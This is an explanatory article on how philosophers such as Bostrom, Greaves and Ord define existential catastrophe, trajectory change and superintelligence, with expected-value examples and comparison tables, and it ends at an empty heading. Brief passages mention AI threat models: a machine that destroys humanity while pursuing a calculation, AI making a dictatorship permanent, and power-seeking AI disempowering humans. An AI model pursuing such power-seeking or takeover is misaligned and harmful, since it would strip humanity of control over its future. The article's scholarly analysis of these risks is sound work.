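# Definitions of existential risk, trajectory change and superintelligence in AI strategy

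## What the three terms are for

Researchers use the terms existential risk, trajectory change and superintelligence to discuss how advanced AI could affect humanity's far future. Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys all or most of the value humanity's future could have had. A trajectory change is a lasting change to the path of civilisation's value over time. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers also gave "existential risk" its technical sense.

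These one-line definitions leave out a good deal of disagreement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves found that what makes an event an existential catastrophe is not completely clear, and that the terminology is not uniform. The vocabulary for AI is even larger. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced systems. People use these words to decide where money and research time should go, so a loose definition can misdirect both.

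### Longtermism, expected value and AI strategy

Much of the vocabulary belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The case for it starts with the number of people who could live in the future. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. That still gives an expected 100 trillion future people, over 10,000 times the number alive today. The paper also assumes that a person's joy or agony counts the same whenever it happens. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) goes further, arguing that effects on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away, are the most important feature of what we do today.

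The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. Although no buyer will receive £3, that is the figure to compare with the ticket's price.

The same calculation applies to larger benefits that are less likely. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With a population of 100 trillion at stake, that reduction of one in two million saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000. On these numbers, the system saves ten times as many lives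 per dollar in expectation as bednets do, even though it will almost certainly never avert an extinction.

That comparison depends heavily on guesses about how long humanity will last. If the chance of lasting a billion years is 0.001% rather than 0.1%, a difference that no evidence could settle, the cost per life rises to $40,000 and the nets save lives more cheaply. Higher guesses change the result much more. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% credence in humanity filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total, far more than any more modest scenario adds. They acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial view of how to treat very small probabilities.

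AI matters to the argument because its effects could last. Greaves and colleagues use the term "persistent state" for a condition that the world stays in once it gets there, like a golf ball that rolls about on a windy green until it drops into a hole. Extinction is one such state. Another could be a world in which AI systems make important decisions for governments and institutions, since these systems can copy their code from machine to machine, which lets them and their values outlast any one machine.

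AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and researchers should do so that the arrival of advanced AI goes well. The LessWrong post *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* describes the subject as having political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. The Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe directed together, described its mission in almost the same words, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018). This overlap in people helps explain why a young policy field uses longtermist terms.

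### Astronomical waste and maxipok

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) argues that advanced technology would allow a very large population to live happily across the accessible region of the universe. Every year of delay in reaching that technology therefore means a year of good lives lost, and on plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should maximise safety rather than the speed of technological progress. By safety he meant the probability that humanity settles space at all.

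A delay removes only the years it lasts, whereas an existential catastrophe removes all or most of the future. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of enjoying a billion good years, all of equal value. The expected value is 800 million good years. A more cautious policy postpones the start by a century but raises the chance to 81%. The delay subtracts 81 expected years (81% of 100), while the extra percentage point adds 10 million. The cautious policy remains better until the delay reaches about 12 million years. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes a delay of several million years as "brief".

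The arithmetic rests on three assumptions: that distant years count in full, that lives that never begin count as a loss, and that the delay brings at least some improvement in safety. The third is a question of fact that the argument does not settle. The argument is not a general case for slowing AI down. In the earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) favoured getting superintelligence early because he thought it would help with other dangers, such as destructive nanotechnology, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

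The 2002 paper also contains the accompanying rule, which Bostrom called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. His 2013 paper derives the rule from the size of the loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. That estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

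Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and said that there are other moral ends. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will always remain, because a physical event in a remote galaxy could in principle destroy us without warning. The worst case of every action is therefore our destruction, so maximin absurdly implies that we should do whatever is most enjoyable before the end. Maxipok avoids this result because it takes the probability of destruction into account.

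However, the rule has the awkward feature of treating all okay outcomes as equal, whether the future is splendid or merely tolerable. Its recommendations therefore depend on the definition of existential catastrophe, which sets the boundary of what counts as okay. Philosophers disagree about whether so much should depend on a single boundary. Greaves and MacAskill cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2013 that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, a broader goal than avoiding catastrophe.

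### How the terms fit together

The three terms belong to different categories. Superintelligence is a possible cause, existential catastrophe is a class of outcomes, and trajectory change is a class of effects. A superintelligence could bring about an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. A superintelligence could also prevent an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war or an engineered virus might destroy humanity's future without any superintelligence being involved.

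"Trajectory change" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it means any lasting change to the path of civilisation's value, including existential catastrophes. The narrow sense excludes changes to whether humanity survives. The table sorts five cases that Bostrom, Greaves, and Greaves and colleagues discuss in some form.

| Case | Superintelligence as the cause? | Existential catastrophe? | Trajectory change, broad sense? | Trajectory change, narrow sense? |
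|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A machine consumes the solar system for a calculation and kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship keeps power for good and most people live in misery | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A warmer climate leaves all later generations somewhat poorer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A conventional world war ends and humanity fully recovers | No | No | No | No |

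The dictatorship is the hardest case to classify in practice. It is a trajectory change in the narrow sense because humanity survives, but it is also an existential catastrophe because nearly everything worth having is lost. Someone who uses "existential risk" only for extinction and "trajectory change" for all other lasting harm will misclassify it or count it twice.

### Four tests for a shared definition

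A researcher working alone can give a word any meaning, but once several people use it to plan, forecast or vote, its definition has to meet some conditions. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements that a legal term be neither too wide nor too narrow, and that it be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. For terms that guide research on the far future, four tests matter most.

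1. It sorts cases consistently. Two people who agree on the facts of a case should put it on the same side of the line. Bostrom's 2002 definition manages this partly by asking whether the damage is permanent. A Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade is a horror from which humanity could recover, so it falls outside, and the same regime made permanent falls inside. "Astronomical waste" shows how a term can fail. Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay, but an Effective Altruism Forum entry, also under the title *Astronomical waste*, collects later writers who apply it to extinction, the very thing he was contrasting with delay.

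2. Two people can give comparable probabilities for it. Humanity has no record of past existential catastrophes from which to read off a frequency, so a probability here expresses how confident the evidence should make us. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and he warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. Vague wording adds a second source of error. Imagine two forecasters who both give extinction a 4% chance and permanent dictatorship a separate 8%. If one takes "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction and the other includes dictatorship, they will report 4% and 12%, and an onlooker will see a threefold disagreement where there is none.

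3. It directs effort to what matters. A definition often stands in for a goal, and the two can come apart. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, whose drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Research priorities can go astray in the same manner. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* contains the complaint that the standard terms have turned early rules of thumb into fixed assumptions, and so draw people away from working out expected values.

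4. People with different values can accept it. This is hard for any definition that mentions value, and Bostrom conceded in 2013 that existential risk is in part an evaluative notion. Greaves points out that some people do not regard human extinction as enormously bad, for instance because of what humans do to other species. They may still want a term that covers a permanent totalitarian takeover. Acceptance need not mean agreement about how bad each event would be. It does require that a person can use the definition without first adopting someone else's moral theory.

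A definition that does better on one test may do worse on another. "Premature human extinction" is easy to apply and to forecast, and people can agree on whether an outcome fits it even if they disagree about how bad that outcome would be. But Greaves judges it too narrow because it leaves out permanent dictatorship. Defining existential catastrophe by lost value includes such a dictatorship, but raises the question of whose values should be used to measure the loss.

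## Defining existential catastrophe

Greaves sorts definitions of existential catastrophe into four groups: extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. All four include an asteroid impact that kills everyone next year, but they differ on whether to include a dictatorship that might one day fall or a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

Each approach needs separate words for the event and its chance of happening, and writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites an example from the researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who gave certain pandemics "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". That could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends in extinction, or that one in ten thousand carries some danger of extinction. The second reading is implausible, since any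 global pandemic carries at least a slight danger.

### Extinction

The simplest candidate definition is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. First, humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, and extinction that comes as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The definition should therefore cover only premature extinction. Second, nothing need have gone wrong if our descendants evolve into what biologists would classify as a different species, or if other beings with our intelligence and capacity for feeling take our place. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" includes descendants who flourish on other planets but excludes unrelated alien civilisations, whose survival would not make up for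 the end of ours.

Bostrom defines "premature" more exactly, as before technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature once its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which rules out chimpanzees. He does not require sentience, so machines without feelings could count as surviving Earth-originating life on his definition but not on Greaves's.

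Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, showed that a definition can give the wrong answer whether its subject is Homo sapiens or Earth-originating intelligent life. Suppose that Homo sapiens evolves over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. If existential catastrophe means the end of Homo sapiens, this counts as one. Now suppose that someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer, and its copies make themselves far more intelligent than people, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, so under the broader definition no catastrophe has happened. Torres tentatively proposed defining the victims as our current population or any future population that we care about. This gives the expected answer in both cases, but only for people who care about the same successors.

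Even a well-worded extinction definition leaves out much of what worries people in the field. Besides permanent dictatorship, Greaves lists a war or pandemic that leaves a small surviving population permanently at subsistence level, and climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. The definition can also put the catastrophe at the wrong moment. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible (*Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, 2015). It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime did the worst of the damage when it took over.

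Cotton-Barratt and Ord still like the simple definition for its clarity. They advise writers who mean extinction to say "extinction risk", a term that needs no explanation.

### Value actually lost

To cover the other cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures this value against a baseline world in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly, so it consists of whatever value that extinction would remove. It includes our effects on animals but excludes the pleasures of aliens who never hear of us. The numerical examples below assign the baseline a value of 0.

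Under this definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterward. Shortly after a totalitarian takeover, observers could say only that it was probably an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. But if takeovers of that kind are likely to destroy most of the future's value, preventing one reduces existential risk, regardless of what that particular regime would have done.

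A stranger consequence is that a kind act can count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not obviously wrong. Calling it a catastrophe would not justify spending anything to stop people from helping pedestrians, since not helping was just as likely to lead to disaster, and just as unpredictably.

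One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm that belongs to the event itself. The Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because people include the deaths in what they mean by "the tsunami". The road-crossing would then cause a catastrophe without being one. However, most of the harm of an extinction or a permanent dictatorship is also outside the event, in the ages that follow, so this rule would exclude the cases the term exists to cover. Another way is to require that the loss follow predictably from the event. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement may as well define the catastrophe by expected value.

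### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X)).

E(now) is the expected value of the world before C enters the calculation, E(C) is its expected value given C, and E(X) is its expected value given immediate, painless extinction. The threshold α is a number below 1 that sets what fraction counts as large. If E(now) is 80, E(X) is 0 and α is 0.9, the loss has to exceed 72, so any event that leaves an expected value below 8 qualifies.

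Greaves prefers to use evidential probabilities in the formula, meaning the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports. Bostrom had already treated existential risk in a similar way in 2002. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, even though physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, because some people feared beforehand that it might and nobody could be sure at the time.

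To tell whether an event would be an existential catastrophe, we have to suppose that it happens and work out the expected value of the future on that supposition. Waiting for the estimate of that value to drop is not enough, because extinction leaves nobody to revise it, and the public's estimate may never fall if a regime's permanence stays secret. We can make the supposition by conditioning or by imaging. Conditioning means treating the event as news and revising every belief the news bears on, including beliefs about the past. Imaging means treating the event as a change in the world and working out what would follow from it, while holding fixed whatever it would not cause.

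Greaves distinguishes the definitions with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim, but a resistance forms and people reasonably hope to win. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. The question is whether the public's later discovery of this is an existential catastrophe.

Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime leaves a future worth 1 and a temporary one leaves a future worth 60, so the expected value before the discovery is 54.1. Conditioning on the discovery makes permanence almost certain and cuts the expected value to about 1, a loss of 98%, so learning the bad news counts as a catastrophe in its own right. Under imaging, the chance stays at 10% and the expected value at 54.1, because evidence of permanence does not make a regime permanent.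 In most of the situations that imaging includes, the evidence the public finds is misleading.

The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, where choosing one box is evidence that a fortune is already inside but doesn't cause it to be there. Greaves prefers imaging because, under it, the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe. She admits that the other verdict would do little practical harm.

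Imaging still leaves a choice about how to describe the event. If the expected value was 80 before the takeover, imaging on "a permanent takeover" reduces it to 1, which easily qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Imaging on "a takeover", with a 10% chance of permanence, reduces it to 54.1, which does not qualify. Two people using the same formula and evidence can therefore disagree because only one of them includes permanence in the description.

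Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined expected value using objective probabilities. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a reader objected that if astronomers discovered a comet on course for Earth, expected value would fall sharply and the discovery itself would count as the catastrophe. One of the two replied that they had chosen objective probabilities to prevent this. When asked where such probabilities come from, he suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

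Greaves argues that the chances cannot be those of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along. They would have to come from a higher level of description, at which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads and President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The regime's secret technology would then count from the start, whether or not anyone knows about it. But there are many such levels, from chemistry to political science, and nobody has shown which one the definition should use. For this reason Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, though there is a problem with these too. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over in that year, then by 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, and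 supposing that it happened does not change the probabilities. She suggests judging a past event by the evidence available before it occurred.

### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Bostrom (2002) described an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition, which Greaves thinks is probably the most cited, covers risks that threaten the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". *The precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

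Neither author specifies what "potential" means. The most literal reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, because even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. A defender could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, which leads back towards expected value.

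Her more practical objection is a case called Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have around a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the future has an expected value of 80 before the takeover, and that afterwards a future in which people escape is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 1. The expected value after the takeover is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The takeover reduces expected value by 78.01, or about 97.5% of the original 80, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.9. But the best possible future is still worth 100, so humanity has lost none of its potential if potential means the best possible future.

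Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case against Bostrom's wording. If a regime takes over but leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, it seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the reasons for preventing it are the same. But it also seems odd to call it one if humanity does escape, since the loss was not permanent. Their own definition counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, and if the hope of escape later disappears, it counts that as a second one.

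With the values above, though, the second event reduces the expected value from 1.99 to 1, a loss of just under half, which meets neither the 50% nor the 90% threshold. If life under the regime is worth 0.1 instead of 1, the loss rises to 91%. Either way, the second event reduces expected value by about one point, compared with 78 for the first, yet a definition based on fractions can count both as existential catastrophes.

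Greaves also considers a reading that Ord mentions, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This reading would exclude many of the worst scenarios, such as a permanent dictatorship, because their danger is that nobody expects humanity to follow that course. The remaining reading equates potential with expected value, so she concludes that definitions based on potential, on their best reading, are equivalent to the expected-value definition. She does not claim that the argument is conclusive.

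The case of the escape hatch is strong evidence against the literal reading. But replacing potential with expected value has a drawback, because the result depends on how hopeful people were beforehand. If an event leaves the future with an expected value of 4, someone who had put it at 80 sees a loss of 95%, while a pessimist who had put it at 5 sees a loss of 20%. They may then disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has occurred, even though they agree about what is left.

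### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes, which replaced the "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" of his 2002 paper. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses | Does it take a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None | No |
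| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later developments permanently ruin | None | Yes |

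"Dismally" means only a small part of the possible value is achieved, and "irremediably" means nobody can feasibly put things right afterwards. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity has mature technology but never uses it well. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. An ephemeral realisation starts well but is bound to decay, perhaps because humanity splits into factions that can never reunite.

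Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, since he thinks people today can do nothing about it except reach maturity in good condition. The possibility still lowers the expected value of reaching maturity safely. If a mature civilisation has a 20% chance of later ruin, and ruin leaves nothing of value, that value falls by 20%.

Permanent stagnation, the class most likely to surprise a newcomer, includes a civilisation that stays somewhat above today's level until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, even if its people are content. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe because he assumes that mature technology could support vastly more good lives, an assumption critics regard as utopian. Ord's categories are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". He would also count a permanent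 halt at the present level if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but may lock in a very bad outcome for the child.

The descriptive classes are easier to apply, since two people who agree on the facts should also agree on whether humanity has gone extinct or stopped short of maturity. But some events in those classes may not be bad. Bostrom accepts this and says that an event need not be bad to meet the definition. An existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

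### Permanence and the size of the loss

Bostrom's definitions require a permanent loss, unlike the bare expected-value formula. Greaves shows the difference with a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and all of them are tortured throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in an extinction.

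Greaves suggests a permanence condition that would exclude this case, on the grounds that the disasters people actually fear would lower the value of the future throughout. Her preferred definition requires both permanence and the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which she measures with evidential probabilities and imaging. The condition makes the term more informative about real dangers, but it also excludes an event that may be as bad as extinction. That exclusion is hard to accept for anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering comes first.

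Requiring permanence can also exclude too much. Torres points out that a disaster that cripples civilisation for a billion years would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered. A dictatorship that people have a small chance of overthrowing poses the same problem on a human timescale. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem only if permanence is judged by the evidence at the time of the event, rather than by what happens later. The dictatorship would then remain an existential catastrophe even if people overthrew it.

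Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value also includes near misses. Readers of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* argued over the prehistoric eruption of Toba. One of them said only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. If the eruption gave humanity a 95% chance of extinction, it removed 95% of expected value while it lasted, even though humanity survived. Someone who finds it absurd to call Toba an existential catastrophe has a reason to define the term by value actually lost.

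An existential catastrophe is permanent but need not be sudden. Convergence Analysis notes that examples tend to be sudden and visibly destructive, such as an engineered pandemic, but that humanity's potential could also be lost slowly or without anyone noticing. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive centuries later. A forecast for "this century" may therefore include a disaster that mainly harms people in later centuries.

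Bostrom says the loss of potential must be "drastic". Ord says he leaves the thresholds vague, but that "very little remains". Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to Ord's definition, because readers might take "destruction" to mean the loss of all of it. Smaller lasting losses would then be trajectory changes that are not existential. Greaves suggests 90% for the threshold α and says 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness as desirable because the concept is vague.

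The choice between a 50% and a 90% threshold affects which events count as existential catastrophes. In her climate case, if a hotter Earth could permanently support only 45% as many people, an expected value of 80 would fall to 36. That 55% loss would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. With the same values as before, the dictatorship with an escape hatch stops qualifying at the 90% threshold once the chance of escape passes about 7%, but at the 50% threshold it qualifies until that chance reaches about 39%. A vague threshold does little harm in discussions of extinction, which meets any threshold. It does more harm in discussions of regimes and partial collapses, where the dispute is often about the size of the loss.

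Some policy writing relies on irreversibility and leaves out the size of the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's wording to distinguish "Strict" loss of control over AI, in which no later action could repair the harm, from "Bounded" forms, which people could in principle reverse. This suits a paper about preparedness, because what people can still do depends on whether the harm is reversible. But an irreversible harm can be small, so a test for existential catastrophe must also include destroyed potential.

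### Existential eucatastrophe

An event might also greatly increase the future's expected value instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and use "existential hope" for the chance of one. Their most confident example is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future far more valuable.

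If people do escape the dictatorship despite the low odds, the expected value rises from 1.99 to 100, and the episode is a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Greaves thinks this description captures why preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, even though its effects turned out far less bad than expected.

Whether reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are one project or two depends on the probabilities. Suppose the future is worth 100 if some development S happens and 5 if it does not, and that S has an even chance. The expected value is 52.5. If S happens, that value rises by 47.5, nearly doubling. If S does not happen, it falls by 47.5, or just over 90%. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If the chance of S is instead 99%, the expected value is 99.05. The failure of S would still be a catastrophe,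 lowering the value by about 94, but S happening would raise it by less than one, which is too little to count as a eucatastrophe.

Ordinary language also distinguishes a catastrophe from a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe. People would call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but it is odd to call never settling one a catastrophe, since nothing has happened. Bostrom's definition compares the future with the best that humanity could reach, so it counts any such failure as a catastrophe, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord see as a weakness. They associate existential hope with efforts to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes. Greaves doubts the connection, since preparing for further dangers is simply a way to reduce existential risk.

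### Descriptive definitions

A definition can also name the outcomes directly, without referring to value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of human-originating civilisation. This suits a paper that compares how moral theories rank such events, because the definition doesn't depend on how bad each theory implies the events are. As a general definition, it would miss a dictatorship under which a large population lives in misery.

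*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on a different outcome, the permanent and collective disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and assigns each its own probability. This makes clear which outcome each probability refers to, but not whether the outcomes are equally bad or why the list includes only these.

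Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, one being that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language. She is not convinced, because anyone who replaces "very bad" with a list of outcomes relies on their own values and factual beliefs to choose them, and a person with different beliefs would choose differently. She would instead keep value in the definition and use it to pick out particular events, such as AI-enabled lock-in, which researchers can then study in less loaded terms.

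### If extinction is not very bad

Besides the harm humans do to animals, some people have other reasons for doubting that premature extinction would be enormously bad. On some person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is unclear how far the absence of future generations counts as a loss. Other views give so much weight to suffering that happiness elsewhere does little to offset it.

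A future with negative expected value is a serious problem for Greaves's inequality, which uses extinction as its measure of a large loss. If someone thinks that humanity's future has an expected value of −10, with painless extinction at 0, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.9 × (−10), or −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, and since 0 is greater than −9, it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad, and that anyone who denies this needs another benchmark. People troubled by the treatment of animals, for example, might use the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

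| Definition | What it gains | What it loses | For someone who doubts that extinction is very bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Clear and fairly easy to forecast | Permanent dictatorship and collapse | The cases are clear, but "catastrophe" may be the wrong word for them |
| Value actually lost | Covers every kind of loss, foreseen or not | Certainty at the time, and it includes unlucky road-crossings | Needs another benchmark |
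| Expected value lost | Handles slim hopes of recovery | Agreement between optimists and pessimists | Needs another benchmark |
| Best possible future lost | Needs no exact probabilities | The dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch | Can work, if they think the best possible future would be good |
| Drastic fall in future population | Needs no agreement about value | Misery in a large population | Usable as a neutral label |

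Bostrom's definition counts all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, whatever its moral value, so a person can accept his classification and still deny that preventing extinction deserves priority. Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman, who holds that it largely does not matter when humankind goes extinct, provided that it does not happen too soon. Lenman could agree with Bostrom that an extinction was an existential catastrophe without agreeing that it mattered very much. They would find it harder to agree on cases of flawed realisation, which nobody can classify without first deciding what a good future contains.

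## Defining and measuring trajectory change

A harm can be too small to count as an existential catastrophe and still last as long as humanity does. If a bad set of social norms made every future century 1% worse, the loss would equal the expected loss from a 1% chance of immediate extinction. Such norms would be a trajectory change in both the broad and the narrow sense.

### Beckstead's development trajectory

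In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) defined the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggested picturing it as a collection of graphs over time, with separate graphs for people's wealth, technology and happiness, and for how well things are going overall.

Beckstead distinguishes three kinds of benefit that good deeds can have. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, the short-run and fairly predictable ones that people usually have in mind. The child may also grow up to be more productive and help the economy grow slightly faster. He calls this speeding up development, since the world moves along the same trajectory more quickly. The third kind is a trajectory change, which puts the world on a different path. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, and the loss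 of a much-loved species of dolphin would be a far smaller one.

To tell faster development from a trajectory change, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so he mostly sped up development. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it is hard to amend. Social scientists call this lasting influence of early choices path dependence. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because so many people have learned to use it, though Beckstead was interested in effects that last much longer.

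Beckstead used the concept of trajectory change to challenge Bostrom's maxipok rule, though he agreed with Bostrom that the future is overwhelmingly important. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, which makes the expected duration at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilisation. By comparison, he thought people could speed up progress this century by decades at best.

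These figures support prioritising existential risk reduction over proximate benefits and faster development, but not over other lasting changes. A project with a one in a thousand chance of making the whole future 0.1% better has about the same expected value as one that cuts extinction risk by one in a million. Preventing an existential catastrophe would do more good than a small improvement in social norms, but the improvement may be much easier to achieve. Beckstead therefore proposed the more general rule of producing positive trajectory changes and avoiding negative ones. Reducing existential risk is one way to follow it.

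Bostrom replied that his concept of existential risk already includes many trajectory changes, such as a permanent lock-in to a radically worse state. He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread evenly in between. He also warned that a principle can be weakened until it is almost certainly true but uninformative.

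Beckstead's argument is stronger as a criticism of maxipok than as a case for working on small trajectory changes. He didn't estimate how hard such changes are to make, and he acknowledged that they are hard to foresee, since nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. So he suggested indirect approaches, such as improving education, science and political systems. He thought existential risk reduction might still be the most attractive option, partly because it works even if we know very little about the far future.

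Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, identify a related gap. The standard case for longtermism concerns a few risks and a few choices. But many longtermists are attracted to the much larger claim that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. For example, a good argument for tracking asteroids does little to support a claim about the long-run effects of better schools.

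### Two senses of the term

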